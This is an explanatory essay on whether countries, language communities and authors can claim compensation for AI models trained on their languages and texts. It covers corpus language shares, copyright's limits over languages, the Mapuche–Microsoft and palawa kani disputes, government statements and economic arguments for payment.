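# Whether countries can claim compensation for AI models trained on their languages and content

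## Where training data comes from and what a claim must show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. It learns to do this from a great many examples, such as web pages, books, newspapers and computer code from all over the world. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the leading models and take most of the revenue. This has led people to ask whether the countries and language communities that produced the text are owed something for it. The same question arises for speech and images. The legal and ethical answers both depend on what goes into a model and how much of that anyone can find out.

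### From web page to model

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that downloads web pages and lets anyone use the copies. A single monthly crawl holds between two and three billion pages. Common Crawl describes its data as a primary source for many language models, typically after others have filtered it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to the technology for researchers, also lists code repositories and digitised books as sources. The finished collection is called the training corpus.

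Most of a raw web crawl is unusable, so it goes through heavy processing before training. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe this process for an open corpus of almost 200 languages. They started with about 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages. Their software extracted the running text from each page, identified its likely language, removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and scored the documents for quality before a final selection. The resulting corpus is about 50 terabytes when compressed and contains 30 trillion tokens. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Different models split text differently, so token counts from two teams rarely match exactly.

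A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. In each training step, the program takes a stretch of tokens, predicts the next one, and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. After trillions of such steps, developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

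A trained model's file of parameters contains no list of sources and is far too small to hold a copy of all the training text. To test their corpus, Oepen and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 46 per parameter. Each page used in training, such as one about fishing in Senegal, may have changed millions of those parameters by tiny amounts. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the corpus, but a model's failure to reproduce a text is no evidence that the text was missing from its training. Estimating how much particular data contributed to a model, known as data attribution, is itself a research problem.

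### How much of the corpus is in which language

English dominates. The table sets it beside Hindi, Swahili and Fijian, a language with about 350,000 speakers.

| Language | Share | Unit and corpus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | pages, Common Crawl, March 2026 | Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE* |
| Hindi | about 0.2% | pages, Common Crawl, earlier crawls | *Chitrakshara* (2026) |
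| Swahili | about 0.005% | tokens, FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | calculated from *AfriqueLLM* (2026) and Oepen and colleagues |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | pages, Common Crawl, March 2026 | Burkert and colleagues |

FineWeb and FineWeb-2 are open corpora that the company Hugging Face made from Common Crawl, the first in English and the second in other languages. *AfriqueLLM* counts 1.05 billion Swahili tokens in FineWeb-2, while Oepen and colleagues report about 22 trillion tokens across both corpora. The two teams may have split the text into tokens differently, so the comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

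These shares have little to do with how many people speak a language. Arabic has 4.1 per cent of the world's speakers but 0.7 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, while Japanese has 1.5 per cent of the speakers and 5.6 per cent of the pages, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text or speech is available for training, even if it has many speakers. Tagalog has some 80 million speakers and Icelandic has 370,000, yet Tagalog's share of the crawl is about a quarter of Icelandic's. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, object to the term because they think it makes scarcity sound like a defect of the language, when it reflects decades in which nobody built the digital infrastructure.

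The counts are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. Common Crawl identifies the main language of each HTML page with software that recognises 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The crawl is also only a sample of the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English makes up 20 per cent of all web pages and Hindi 3.77 per cent, nearly nineteen times the Hindi share in the table. If that estimate is roughly right, Common Crawl missed most Hindi pages. A country could complain that its language was neglected, but this would be a weak basis for compensation because no model was trained on text that nobody collected.

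Corpus builders then change the proportions of languages again. Oepen and colleagues found that English makes up 78 per cent of the tokens in the FineWeb corpora, 55 per cent in HPLT 3.0 and 38 per cent in Google's MADLAD-400. A language's share of the training data therefore depends partly on the builders' choices, and it differs from one model to the next.

Outsiders cannot look up that decision for commercial models. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what to reveal and usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private, including which corpora they used and how they processed them. Some research groups publish everything. The team behind the OLMo models, for example, released Dolma, the full pre-training dataset of its first model family. Letting people download a model's weights does not disclose its training data. The figures above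 therefore describe open corpora that resemble what the leading companies probably use, and nobody outside those companies can say how much Swahili went into Claude or GPT.

### Why a language share is not a country share

If companies published the share of each language in their training data, a government still would not know what its own country had supplied. French text may come from France, Senegal or Quebec. In Common Crawl's 2026 statistics, French accounts for 4.61 per cent of pages, but addresses ending in .fr account for only 1.88 per cent. Even if every .fr page were in French, well over half of the French pages would be on other domains, some of them Belgian, Canadian or African and many of them .com.

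India has the opposite difficulty, because much of its writing is in English and is counted in the English total. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4, an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of it, and servers in India hosted 3.4 per cent, the second-largest share. The corpora differ, so the comparison is loose, but India may well have contributed far more English than Hindi. Indian sites in English also have their own mix of topics. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) compared the cultural topics on websites from different countries that share a language. Indian and American sites in English differed almost as much as Egyptian and Moroccan sites in Arabic, and more than Chinese and Taiwanese sites in Chinese.

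Governments also publish in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for state-owned and state-influenced news outlets. It found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets, 3.58 million from Qatari outlets and 2.35 million from Chinese outlets. The Qatari and Chinese outlets had several times more pages in the English corpus than in the multilingual one. India had very few pages because its state media work mainly through radio and television.

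Several groups have tried to map whole corpora by country. The simplest method is to sort pages by the ending of their web address. Common Crawl assigns 29.70 per cent of its 2026 pages to Europe this way, 8.89 per cent to Asia, 2.97 per cent to South America and 0.61 per cent to Africa. North America gets only 1.59 per cent, which is far too low as an estimate of how much is written there. American sites mostly use .com, and the 44.95 per cent of pages on .com and .net are not assigned to any continent.

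For *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin and colleagues searched the web address of each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for clues to its location: a country ending, a code such as "en-gb", or a match in a table of 1.3 million address patterns built from past crawls. They could place 25.61 per cent of the documents. In samples of their most confident labels, the label matched the server's country in 21.9 per cent of cases and the locale the page declared in 41.4 per cent. They do not treat every mismatch as an error, since a Kenyan newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but they tell users not to read the labels as the author's location.

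The number of pages in a language may also be a poor guide to who wrote them. In a third of the language-and-country groups that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined, one website supplied more than half the documents, and 83 groups relied on a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine-translated pages. Biblical websites supply more than half the documents for up to 25 of the smaller languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African. State media account for 7 per cent of Hausa pages in FineWeb-2, and Li and colleagues class nearly all of these outlets as editorially independent, as they do the BBC. The BBC has a Hausa service, so some of the Hausa text may belong to it, and a payment to the owners of "Hausa data" could go to a British broadcaster.

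Different methods give very different answers. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets by Longpre and colleagues, in which South American material averaged less than 0.2 per cent, whereas domain endings suggest 2.97 per cent for the crawl. The two figures measure different collections, but a claimant would have reason to quote the higher one and a company the lower. No one can currently state a country's share of a web corpus precisely enough for a payment formula.

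### The five parts of a claim

Anyone seeking compensation must show who is owed, what they contributed, why that entitles them to payment, how much they are owed, and who owes it and can be made to pay. Swahili is a useful test case because tens of millions of people speak it across several East African countries.

The claimant is whoever would receive the money, such as a Kenyan novelist, a newspaper, an association of speakers or the Tanzanian government. Their claims would be quite different even if they rested on the same web pages. The claimant must show a contribution, meaning that their material went into a particular model and made some difference to it. Secrecy about training data makes it hard to show that the material was used, and its effect is hard to isolate because training mixes the influence of all the data in the model's weights.

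A claimant must show a ground of entitlement, meaning a reason why this company owes payment for this use. Having contributed to the training data is not enough by itself, since people learn from one another's writing all the time and owe nothing for it. For example, a newspaper in Nairobi might have server logs that prove a crawler copied its entire archive, and still lose because an exception in the relevant copyright law permits the copying.

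Setting the amount requires a sum to divide and a rule for dividing it. If a $1 billion fund paid out in proportion to the shares in the table above, Swahili would receive about $48,000, Fijian about $1,000 and Hindi about $2 million. Paying by number of speakers would produce very different sums, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the measurement of each language's share.

Finally, the claimant must identify which organisation owes the money and find a court or regulator with power over it. Different organisations may crawl the page, filter the corpus, train the model and sell the product, possibly in four countries. Even a strong claim will not produce compensation if the company has no office, assets or customers within reach of that court or regulator.

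### Moral claims, legal claims and proposals

People who say AI companies "owe" a country for its data may mean any of three things, each with a different standard of proof.

A moral claim is an argument that payment would be fair. Marivate (2026) makes part of this argument in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, describing how researchers have harvested language as a raw resource and asked communities for labour without commensurate recognition, financial benefit or control. Even Common Crawl, which collects web data, has written that languages, and whatever people write in them, "belong in the end to their respective linguistic communities". Common Crawl wrote this in a post inviting speakers to suggest more websites for it to crawl, and no court would treat the statement as a promise to pay.

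A claimant relying on existing law must identify a statute, treaty or contract that was in force when the company acted, and show that it covers what the company did. Copyright is the obvious candidate, but it protects particular works, so it may support a claim by a novelist who writes in Swahili but not a claim over the language itself.

A proposal for new law asks a legislature to create an entitlement that does not yet exist. Khanna and Li combine such a proposal with a moral argument when they call for mechanisms to redistribute the economic value of AI to the language communities whose data underpins it. The absence of this right in present law is no objection to their proposal, but they do have to say who would pay, how much and to whom. A legislature has one advantage over a court here, because it can set a rate or a fund by statute without waiting for anyone to measure what each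 text contributed.

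## Whether the claimant is an author, a language community or a state

A Swahili novelist, an association of Swahili speakers and the Tanzanian government could all seek payment from a company that trained a model on Swahili text. Each would be claiming for something different, and paying one would not settle the other two claims.

### What each claimant could claim for

An author claims compensation for works, such as a novel, a news report or a forum post. Authors often sign their rights over to a publisher or an employer, so lawyers call the owner of the copyright the rightsholder. The language of the work doesn't affect these rights. A Kenyan who writes in English has the same rights as one who writes in Swahili, and the BBC has the same rights in its Hausa reports as in its English ones.

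A language community claims compensation for its language and for the songs, stories and knowledge its members have handed down, none of which any single member created. Copyright may give an outsider more than it gives the community. In Western law, the person who writes down or records such knowledge becomes the copyright owner, according to a guide quoted in Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms*. If an elder tells a story to a visiting linguist, the linguist may own the rights in the transcript. Some smaller languages have web text that comes mostly from biblical websites, so copyright payments for those languages could go largely to Bible publishers.

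A state can claim as a trustee for its people, in which case it ought to pass the money on to them. It can also claim for itself, most plausibly as the owner of copyright in official publications and state broadcasts. This is an author's claim with a government as the rightsholder. It would produce odd results, because Russia and Qatar, whose state-linked outlets have millions of English pages in the FineWeb corpora, would have far more to claim for than India. A claim that the national culture itself belongs to the state has much less legal support, although some countries do give the state rights in folklore.

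### Why copyright stops short of a language

Copyright covers the particular way an author expresses something. US law, which governs Wikipedia's operator and many of the leading AI companies, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Brad Newberg, an intellectual property lawyer, told Robertson in *Can you own a language?* that a language is a series of facts, and that nobody can own facts. For example, it is a fact that "mapu" means land in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina, so anyone may list the word in a dictionary. Copying another dictionary's example sentences or grammar notes is riskier, because somebody composed them.

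People who invented a language have done no better. James Cooke Brown created Loglan to test whether the language people speak determines how they think. When a user wrote a flashcard program for his own version of Loglan, Brown reportedly demanded royalties and said he owned the copyright in the individual words. Robertson writes that the dispute reached court as a trademark case about the name, and that Brown lost because the court held that "Loglan" was simply what the language was called.

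There is also the practical objection that if someone owned a language's vocabulary, every poet and schoolteacher who used it would need the owner's permission. Spain could charge Mexico for using Spanish. The blog of PARADISEC, an archive of recordings from endangered cultures, quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who suspected that treating languages as property would "surprise and displease" many of the people who first supported the idea.

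Developers copy texts to train a model, and the texts' authors may have a copyright claim for the copying. From those texts the model learns how Swahili forms its plurals and which words tend to follow which, and nobody owns these patterns. A government or community therefore has a weaker case when it objects to the use of its language than when it objects to the copying of texts.

Trademark law gives communities a little more help. The company Sheuen Patagonia applied to register a word from the language of the Selk'nam, an Indigenous people of Tierra del Fuego, as a trademark. Chile's trademark office refused because buyers might think the products came from the Selk'nam, and an appeal court agreed, according to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The ruling stopped the company from monopolising the word but gave the Selk'nam no right to charge for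 its use.

### The Mapuche and Microsoft

The best-known attempt to take a technology company to court over a language concerned Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche. In November 2003 the Chilean government signed an agreement with Microsoft to produce a version of Windows XP in Mapudungun (Doyle 2009, *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*). The government presented the project as a way to help the language survive and bring the Mapuche online.

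In August 2005 a gathering of traditional Mapuche authorities wrote to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. In *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)*, Huilcaman, Antilao and colleagues (2005) said that only the Mapuche people held the right to their cultural heritage, and complained of "intellectual piracy". They wrote that Chile's education ministry, its Indigenous development agency and a university had granted themselves the right to manage a language that was not theirs. They cited a United Nations rapporteur's view that nobody should record, study or use Indigenous heritage without the free and informed consent of its traditional owners. They urged Gates to revise the agreement and offered to talk, but did not ask him for money.

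Other Mapuche objections were closer to an economic claim. Doyle quotes a statement that the Mapuche must be the first to benefit from their knowledge, and reports the complaint that anyone who wanted the program would have to buy a licence from Microsoft. But the main grievance was that two outsiders had made a deal about the language without asking its speakers.

Microsoft launched the software in October 2006, and the following month Mapuche leaders went to court in the southern city of Temuco. A judge there ruled that a court in Santiago should consider the matter, according to the Reuters report *Mapuche Indians to Bill Gates* (Long, 2006). No final ruling appears to be on record, so the case is poor evidence of what a Chilean court would have decided.

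### The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre and Wikipedia

palawa kani, which its speakers write without capitals, is about as close as a living community's language comes to having an identifiable maker. Colonisation left Tasmania's original languages without speakers. Since the early 1990s the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, has rebuilt a single language from the remains of somewhere between eight and 16. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines* explains the method. More than twenty European recorders had written down Aboriginal words, each in the spelling habits of his own language. The Centre's researchers compared all the spellings of a word, judged which recorders were reliable, worked out the likeliest sounds, and wrote the result in an alphabet designed for the purpose.

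In 2012 the Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove English Wikipedia's article on palawa kani. The Foundation understood this as a claim to copyright in the whole language and refused. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Kudos To Wikimedia Foundation For Resisting All Government Requests To Censor Content* (2014) quotes the Foundation as writing that copyright law "simply cannot be used to stop people from using an entire language". The Centre felt it lacked the resources to take the matter further, and the dispute ended without going to court.

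The Centre also had a narrower complaint. Its language programme coordinator, Annie Reynolds, said in Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017) that most of the article was wrong and that some of it came from the programme's materials without permission. Copyright ordinarily covers copied passages, and a request limited to them might have had more success. Reynolds preferred to base the claim to the language on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. She acknowledged to Robertson that nobody can enforce the declaration in court unless a country writes it into national law.

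The Centre's own account of its work makes a copyright claim even harder. The Centre insists that its researchers recovered real words and did not make any up, which matters a great deal to the people who now speak them. But an author has to have created something, and US copyright law expressly excludes discoveries, so evidence that the language is authentic weakens any claim to have written it.

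The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre does not seem to have been seeking money either. Under its *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019), the Centre lets anyone use its place names, asks non-Aboriginal people to apply before using other words, and keeps the dictionaries within the community, but it sets no fee. Given the outcome on Wikipedia, if an AI developer had to pay the copyright owners of everything in its training corpus, the payment for the palawa kani article would go to the volunteers who wrote it rather than to the Aboriginal community.

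More recent complaints about AI also emphasise control. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours (about 0.2 per cent) in Māori. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, responded in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that communities should decide whether anyone uses their data and for what. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data. Without a legal right, communities rely mainly on embarrassing companies. This sometimes works. After Māori objections in 2001, Lego promised to drop the most offensive Polynesian names from future toys. But Lego had customers to lose and knew who was complaining, while a company that trains on a web crawl may not know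 it has used a community's recordings.

### Who speaks for a language

A company that wanted to pay would need to find somebody entitled to take the money. That would have been contentious even in Tasmania, with one small population and one organisation running the revival, because paying the Centre for "the Tasmanian language" would have started the same argument as its role in naming places. The Tasmanian Government's *Aboriginal and Dual Naming Policy* once named the Centre as the recognised representative language organisation, whose advice the state would take on Aboriginal place names. When the government later consulted on the policy, all ten respondents who answered the question wanted it to admit other Tasmanian languages too. *Issue 4*, the government's summary of the responses, reports that one group would have been more supportive of palawa kani if the Centre had consulted it.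 Another respondent found the use of palawa kani for place names offensive. The government then let all Aboriginal communities take part, and the Centre stayed out of the new process because it disagreed with the change, according to an official quoted in Right Now's *Renaming N-word Rock*.

The Mapuche were not united either. They speak their language in about twenty ways and write it in several alphabets, only one of which the Microsoft project adopted. Aucán Huilcamán, who led the opposition, was also running for president of Chile at the time, according to Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido*. A company could have found support or opposition among the Mapuche by choosing whom to ask.

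States are easier to identify as claimants because they have recognized governments, which can also afford a long legal dispute and pass laws. But their borders rarely match those of a language. The Chilean government could not speak for Mapuche people in Argentina. If Tanzania collected a payment for Swahili, Kenya would want a share, and the two governments would have to agree how to divide the money, whether by number of speakers, by number of web pages or in some other way. The text itself seldom shows which country it came from.

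Emigration also makes it harder to define whom a state could claim for. A Tanzanian who blogs in Swahili from London contributes to the Swahili in the corpus, and her British-born children may write in Swahili without being Tanzanian citizens. Any rule Tanzania used to define "its people" would leave out some people who wrote the text or include many who wrote none of it. Native American tribes already face a similar problem. A recognised tribe in the United States can restrict data collection on its reservation, Running Wolf told Context, but it cannot stop a company from recording speakers who live elsewhere.

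The case for payment to a state is weakest where that state tried to stamp out the language. Víctor Naguil, a leader of the Mapuche party Wallmapuwen, wrote in the newspaper Azkintuwe (2007) that teachers in Chilean classrooms caned children or made them kneel on dried peas or wheat to rid them of Mapudungun. In *Indigenous ownership of their languages*, Swerlick (2006) compared Microsoft's agreement with Chile to asking the US government for help with a Sioux version of Windows. A state with such a history is partly responsible for how little text exists in the language, and it would now be paid for what survived.

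Any government might also keep the money. A claim made in the name of the people does not by itself oblige the government to pay them, and a minority that the state barely recognises would struggle to sue for its share. A law could reduce this risk by naming the recipients and requiring published accounts, or by having companies pay a community body directly. Direct payment would again raise the question of which body should receive the money, but at least the dispute would be among speakers of the language.

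### What governments have asked for so far

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a joint statement on the governance of AI. Its paragraph on intellectual property is the closest states have come to collectively demanding payment. The leaders called for protection, "in particular copyright", against unauthorised use by AI, to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms". They did not say who should be paid, but since the payment rests on copyright, it would go to rightsholders, and a government would be paid only for works whose copyright it owned.

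The leaders could have asked for more elsewhere in the statement but did not. They recognised a risk that AI developers would misappropriate knowledge and heritage, and proposed ethical frameworks and more inclusive datasets in response. On data governance, they wanted developing countries to have access to good data, which is almost the opposite of charging for it. They affirmed every country's right to make its own rules for AI within its jurisdiction, so any payment scheme would depend largely on national law. China's membership may have encouraged restraint, because Chinese companies build some of the leading models and would have to pay too.

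In their declaration at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments described the guidelines and principles that the summit could advance as "voluntary and non-binding". *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that BRICS leaders spoke of AI's "immense opportunities" for growth when they met that September.

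Campaigners have gone further than governments. At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for an end to "AI extractivism" and a fairer division of the benefits, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. They wanted to apply the principle from climate diplomacy that all countries share responsibility but richer ones carry more of it. Their case included data but rested mainly on the labour, minerals, energy and infrastructure that poorer countries supply to the industry.

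No government appears to have publicly asked AI companies to pay its own treasury for training on its people's language or culture. One likely reason is that other governments could then make the same demand of that country's companies. If Brazil could charge American companies for using Brazilian Portuguese, Portugal could charge Brazilian companies for using the language the two countries share. A government that mainly wants revenue can more easily tax AI companies, which doesn't require it to claim ownership of anything they used.

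## The arguments from fairness and economics

Compensation, unlike a tax, is payment for something a company took, used or damaged, so anyone who asks for it has to give a reason. Supporters of payment argue that the data made the product valuable, that companies exploited the people who supplied it, that AI destroys people's income, or that nobody will produce good data in future without pay. These arguments favour different claimants. A Swahili translator who has lost her clients can claim for lost income even if she never published anything online. A Swahili blogger who has lost nothing would have to argue instead that her writing helped make the product valuable or that the company exploited her.

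### Contribution

A language model would be useless without training data, and people whose work makes a product valuable seem to deserve part of what it earns. If both are true, AI companies should share their revenue with the people who produced the data. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) ask whether creators will share in the value they create, and propose a new legal right called "learnright".

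The economist Glen Weyl, the legal scholar Eric Posner, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and other supporters of "data as labor" extend the argument to ordinary people. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) summarises their view that data is a key input for technology firms and that the people who provide it may get too little for it, perhaps because the firms have market power.

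The comparison with labour fits translators particularly well. Translation agencies keep a "translation memory", a database that pairs each original sentence with its translation. In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) describes how agencies use it to cut a translator's rate when a new sentence resembles an old one, and how some large agencies train their own translation software on it. An agency could answer that it has already paid for the work, but Yamada objects that clients treat the original fee as covering every later use, including machine learning. A forum post is less like labour, since its writer was not working for anyone.

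OpenAI disputes the premise about value. When the New York Times sued it, the company replied that no single source, including the Times, was "significant for the model's intended learning" (Gans, 2024, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*). That reasoning applies even more strongly to a smaller source, such as a Fijian village newsletter, but it would also show that no single voter matters in an election. Gans accepts in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* that each piece of content has limited value on its own, but adds that training would be in trouble if none were available. The objection is therefore an argument against paying individuals by their separate effects, but a much weaker one against paying a large group.

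In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people cannot provide benefits nobody requested and then demand payment for them. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns providing a day's entertainment. One resident has enjoyed listening from his window, and the neighbours now tell him it is his turn to give up a day. Nozick thought the resident had no duty to do so. By the same reasoning, people who wrote in Swahili for their own purposes cannot demand payment when someone later finds the text useful.

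Unlike the listener at the window, an AI company seeks out the benefit. It sent a crawler to fetch the pages, paid to store them and wrote software to pick out the best ones. The company therefore can't object that the benefit was unrequested, but this doesn't establish that it owes a debt. Few people would say that someone who crosses town to admire front gardens owes the gardeners anything.

Suppose a linguist spends two years in a village, learns the language by talking to people there, and then makes her living selling translations. She should be honest about why she came, and she should probably pay anyone who gave her formal lessons, but it would be odd to say she owes the village a share of every fee for the rest of her career. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) applies the same standard to software. It argues that learning "by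 brains or machines" is not a matter for copyright, and that the law should regulate only what a model produces.

One objection to the comparison with a linguist is that she can translate only a few thousand words a day, while a model can serve millions of customers at once. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, want new law for the new situation. Suppose the linguist could make a million copies of herself and undercut every interpreter in the region. Many people would then think she owed something. The villagers would have taught her no more than before, so the difference is the harm to the interpreters. If she had instead learned the language by hiding recorders in people's kitchens, the villagers would have a serious complaint about consent, whatever she earned. Contribution alone therefore seems a weak reason to pay, although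 it may be a sensible way to divide the money when there is some other reason to pay.

### Exploitation and "data colonialism"

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) for the way companies turn human life into data and profit from it. They mean the term literally, as a new stage of colonialism. The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar argument about AI in *Data Rich* (2026). She objects to calling poorer countries "data rich" because it encourages wealthy countries to extract data alongside minerals and labour. She quotes the two leaders of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, who compare the loss of Māori land with companies taking a people's data for AI and then trying to sell it back to them as a service.

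The argument supports compensation only if companies took the data without real consent, the suppliers were too weak to bargain, the companies kept an unfair share of the gain, and payment is a suitable remedy.

A company could say that people consented when they put their text on the open web. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, think publishers accepted a bargain, supplying content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic, and that this bargain has broken down. Downes (2026), in a commentary on their paper, replies that there was never any bargain and that most people online are "just talking to each other". If Downes is right, AI companies broke no promise to those people. But they did not agree to train a commercial product either, so the premise that people did not consent still holds for much of the web.

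The comparison with land has a weakness, because a family that loses its farm can no longer grow food there, whereas a Māori speaker whose recording ends up in a corpus still has the recording and the language. But exploitation doesn't require a loss. An employer who pays a desperate man a dollar a day may be exploiting him even though the man is a dollar better off. The complaint is about how the two sides divide the gain, so its supporters need some idea of a fair division.

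A company may gain little from training on a small language. It would probably earn almost the same profit without Fijian data, for example, so it is hard to say that the profit comes from exploiting Fijians. The premise about unfair gain applies better to a product that depends on one community's data, such as a speech recogniser for its language.

Hao prefers small models under community control and does not ask for payment. She thinks countries that offer their data for a seat at the table are repeating history. Her example is Te Hiku Media, which built its own speech recognition for Māori, consulted the community throughout, and promised never to give the data to large technology companies. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, cite research warning that language technology can become extractive when communities are treated only as sources of data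 "rather than as co-designers or beneficiaries". Payment would make a community a beneficiary but give it no say over the next model. The exploitation argument supports a right to refuse better than it supports a particular sum of money.

### Loss

Someone who uses your work to take your customers should arguably compensate you for the loss. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, fear that cheap AI content will push the value of many creators' labour below subsistence. Some evidence of loss comes from a January 2024 Society of Authors survey, cited by Yamada, in which more than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work to generative AI and more than 40 per cent said their income had fallen in value. Translators with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for the profession as a whole.

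Critics doubt that AI output replaces the original work. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* ridicules the idea that fans of the Bridgerton novels would settle for any machine-written romance novel. That is a fair point about a famous novelist, but it is much less reassuring for a translator of instruction manuals, whose readers don't know her name.

An article from Bowdoin College distinguishes the market for training material from the market for finished content. It argues that AI firms profit by selling predictions, and that these profits are not revenue creators have lost. But the source of a company's profit doesn't determine whether it has harmed anyone. A steel mill, for example, earns its money by selling steel but can still ruin fishermen downstream by polluting the river.

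A harder objection is that people don't usually owe compensation to the competitors they take business from. A cheaper translator who moves to town owes the existing ones nothing. Supporters of payment would answer that an AI company competes with translators by using their own translations. This is often true of translators as a group, but each translator's losses don't match how much of their work was used. A Swahili translator who never published anything may lose as many clients as a colleague whose whole output is in the training data, and leaving out the colleague's work probably wouldn't have prevented either one's losses.

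American courts have met the same difficulty. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria accepted in principle that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, which lawyers call market dilution, but he ruled against the thirteen authors in the case because they had not proved it, according to the Mass Law Blog. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. Publishers in that litigation say OpenAI's products compete with their work. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the judge in the OpenAI case had yet to decide whether the training was lawful.

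### Gans's proposal to pay for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes compensating creators only for their losses. Companies could train on any content without permission. After a model's release, any creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could claim lost profits, meaning what she would have earned without the AI minus what she earns now. He repeated the proposal in an October 2026 essay, "Permission to Learn". According to Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026), Gans would also abolish statutory damages for training copies. American courts can award these fixed sums per work without proof of loss.

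The proposal comes from a mathematical model. Suppose a Nairobi magazine has 1,000 potential readers, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $10. The magazine earns the most by charging $5, which half of them will pay, for revenue of $2,500. Then a chatbot appears that can reproduce the magazine's content one time in five. The most each reader would pay falls by a fifth, the best price falls to $4, and revenue falls to $2,000. Under Gans's rule, the AI company would pay the magazine the $500 difference. The magazine would then have the same reason to invest in good articles as before, and the company could still train on all of them.

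The published version of *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) finds that this arrangement can produce more expected social welfare than either full copyright or none. The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are too many works for companies and creators to negotiate in advance, that everyone learns the size of each creator's loss after the launch, and that the company can afford to pay.

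Brinsa objects that creators would have to pay experts to prove what they would have earned in a world without AI. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect. A court could also rule that training is lawful long before Congress passes a law on compensation, and Congress might never pass one. Creators would then have no legal claim over training and no compensation law to replace it.

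Most of the claimants governments care about would get nothing. A language community that sells no publications would have no lost profits to claim. A small Hausa newspaper might lose half its income and still fall below the threshold. It is also unclear what a displaced translator would get. The definition of lost profits seems to cover her, but in the economic model, creators lose money only when AI reproduces their own content. Her clients may have left because the software translates well in general.

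### Incentives and the cost of charging for data

The incentive argument concerns the future supply of data. Good data takes effort to produce, and people make less of it when they expect less in return. AI needs this data but also reduces the return on producing it. A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) cites evidence that creators produce less after they learn that developers train on their works, and suggests that compensation could restore the incentive. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite research showing that the more valuable content is, the more likely its owners are to withhold it.

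Payment cannot encourage people to write pages that already exist, so the incentive argument does not support a country's claim to compensation for what is already in Common Crawl. According to the European Parliament briefing, the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future work, not to insure the income from old work. People also don't need payment to chat on forums. The argument is much stronger for things that speakers of a low-resource language would not otherwise produce, such as transcribed speech and careful translations. Yamada cites research in which relatively small amounts of translated text improved multilingual models, so paying people to translate more could be worthwhile.

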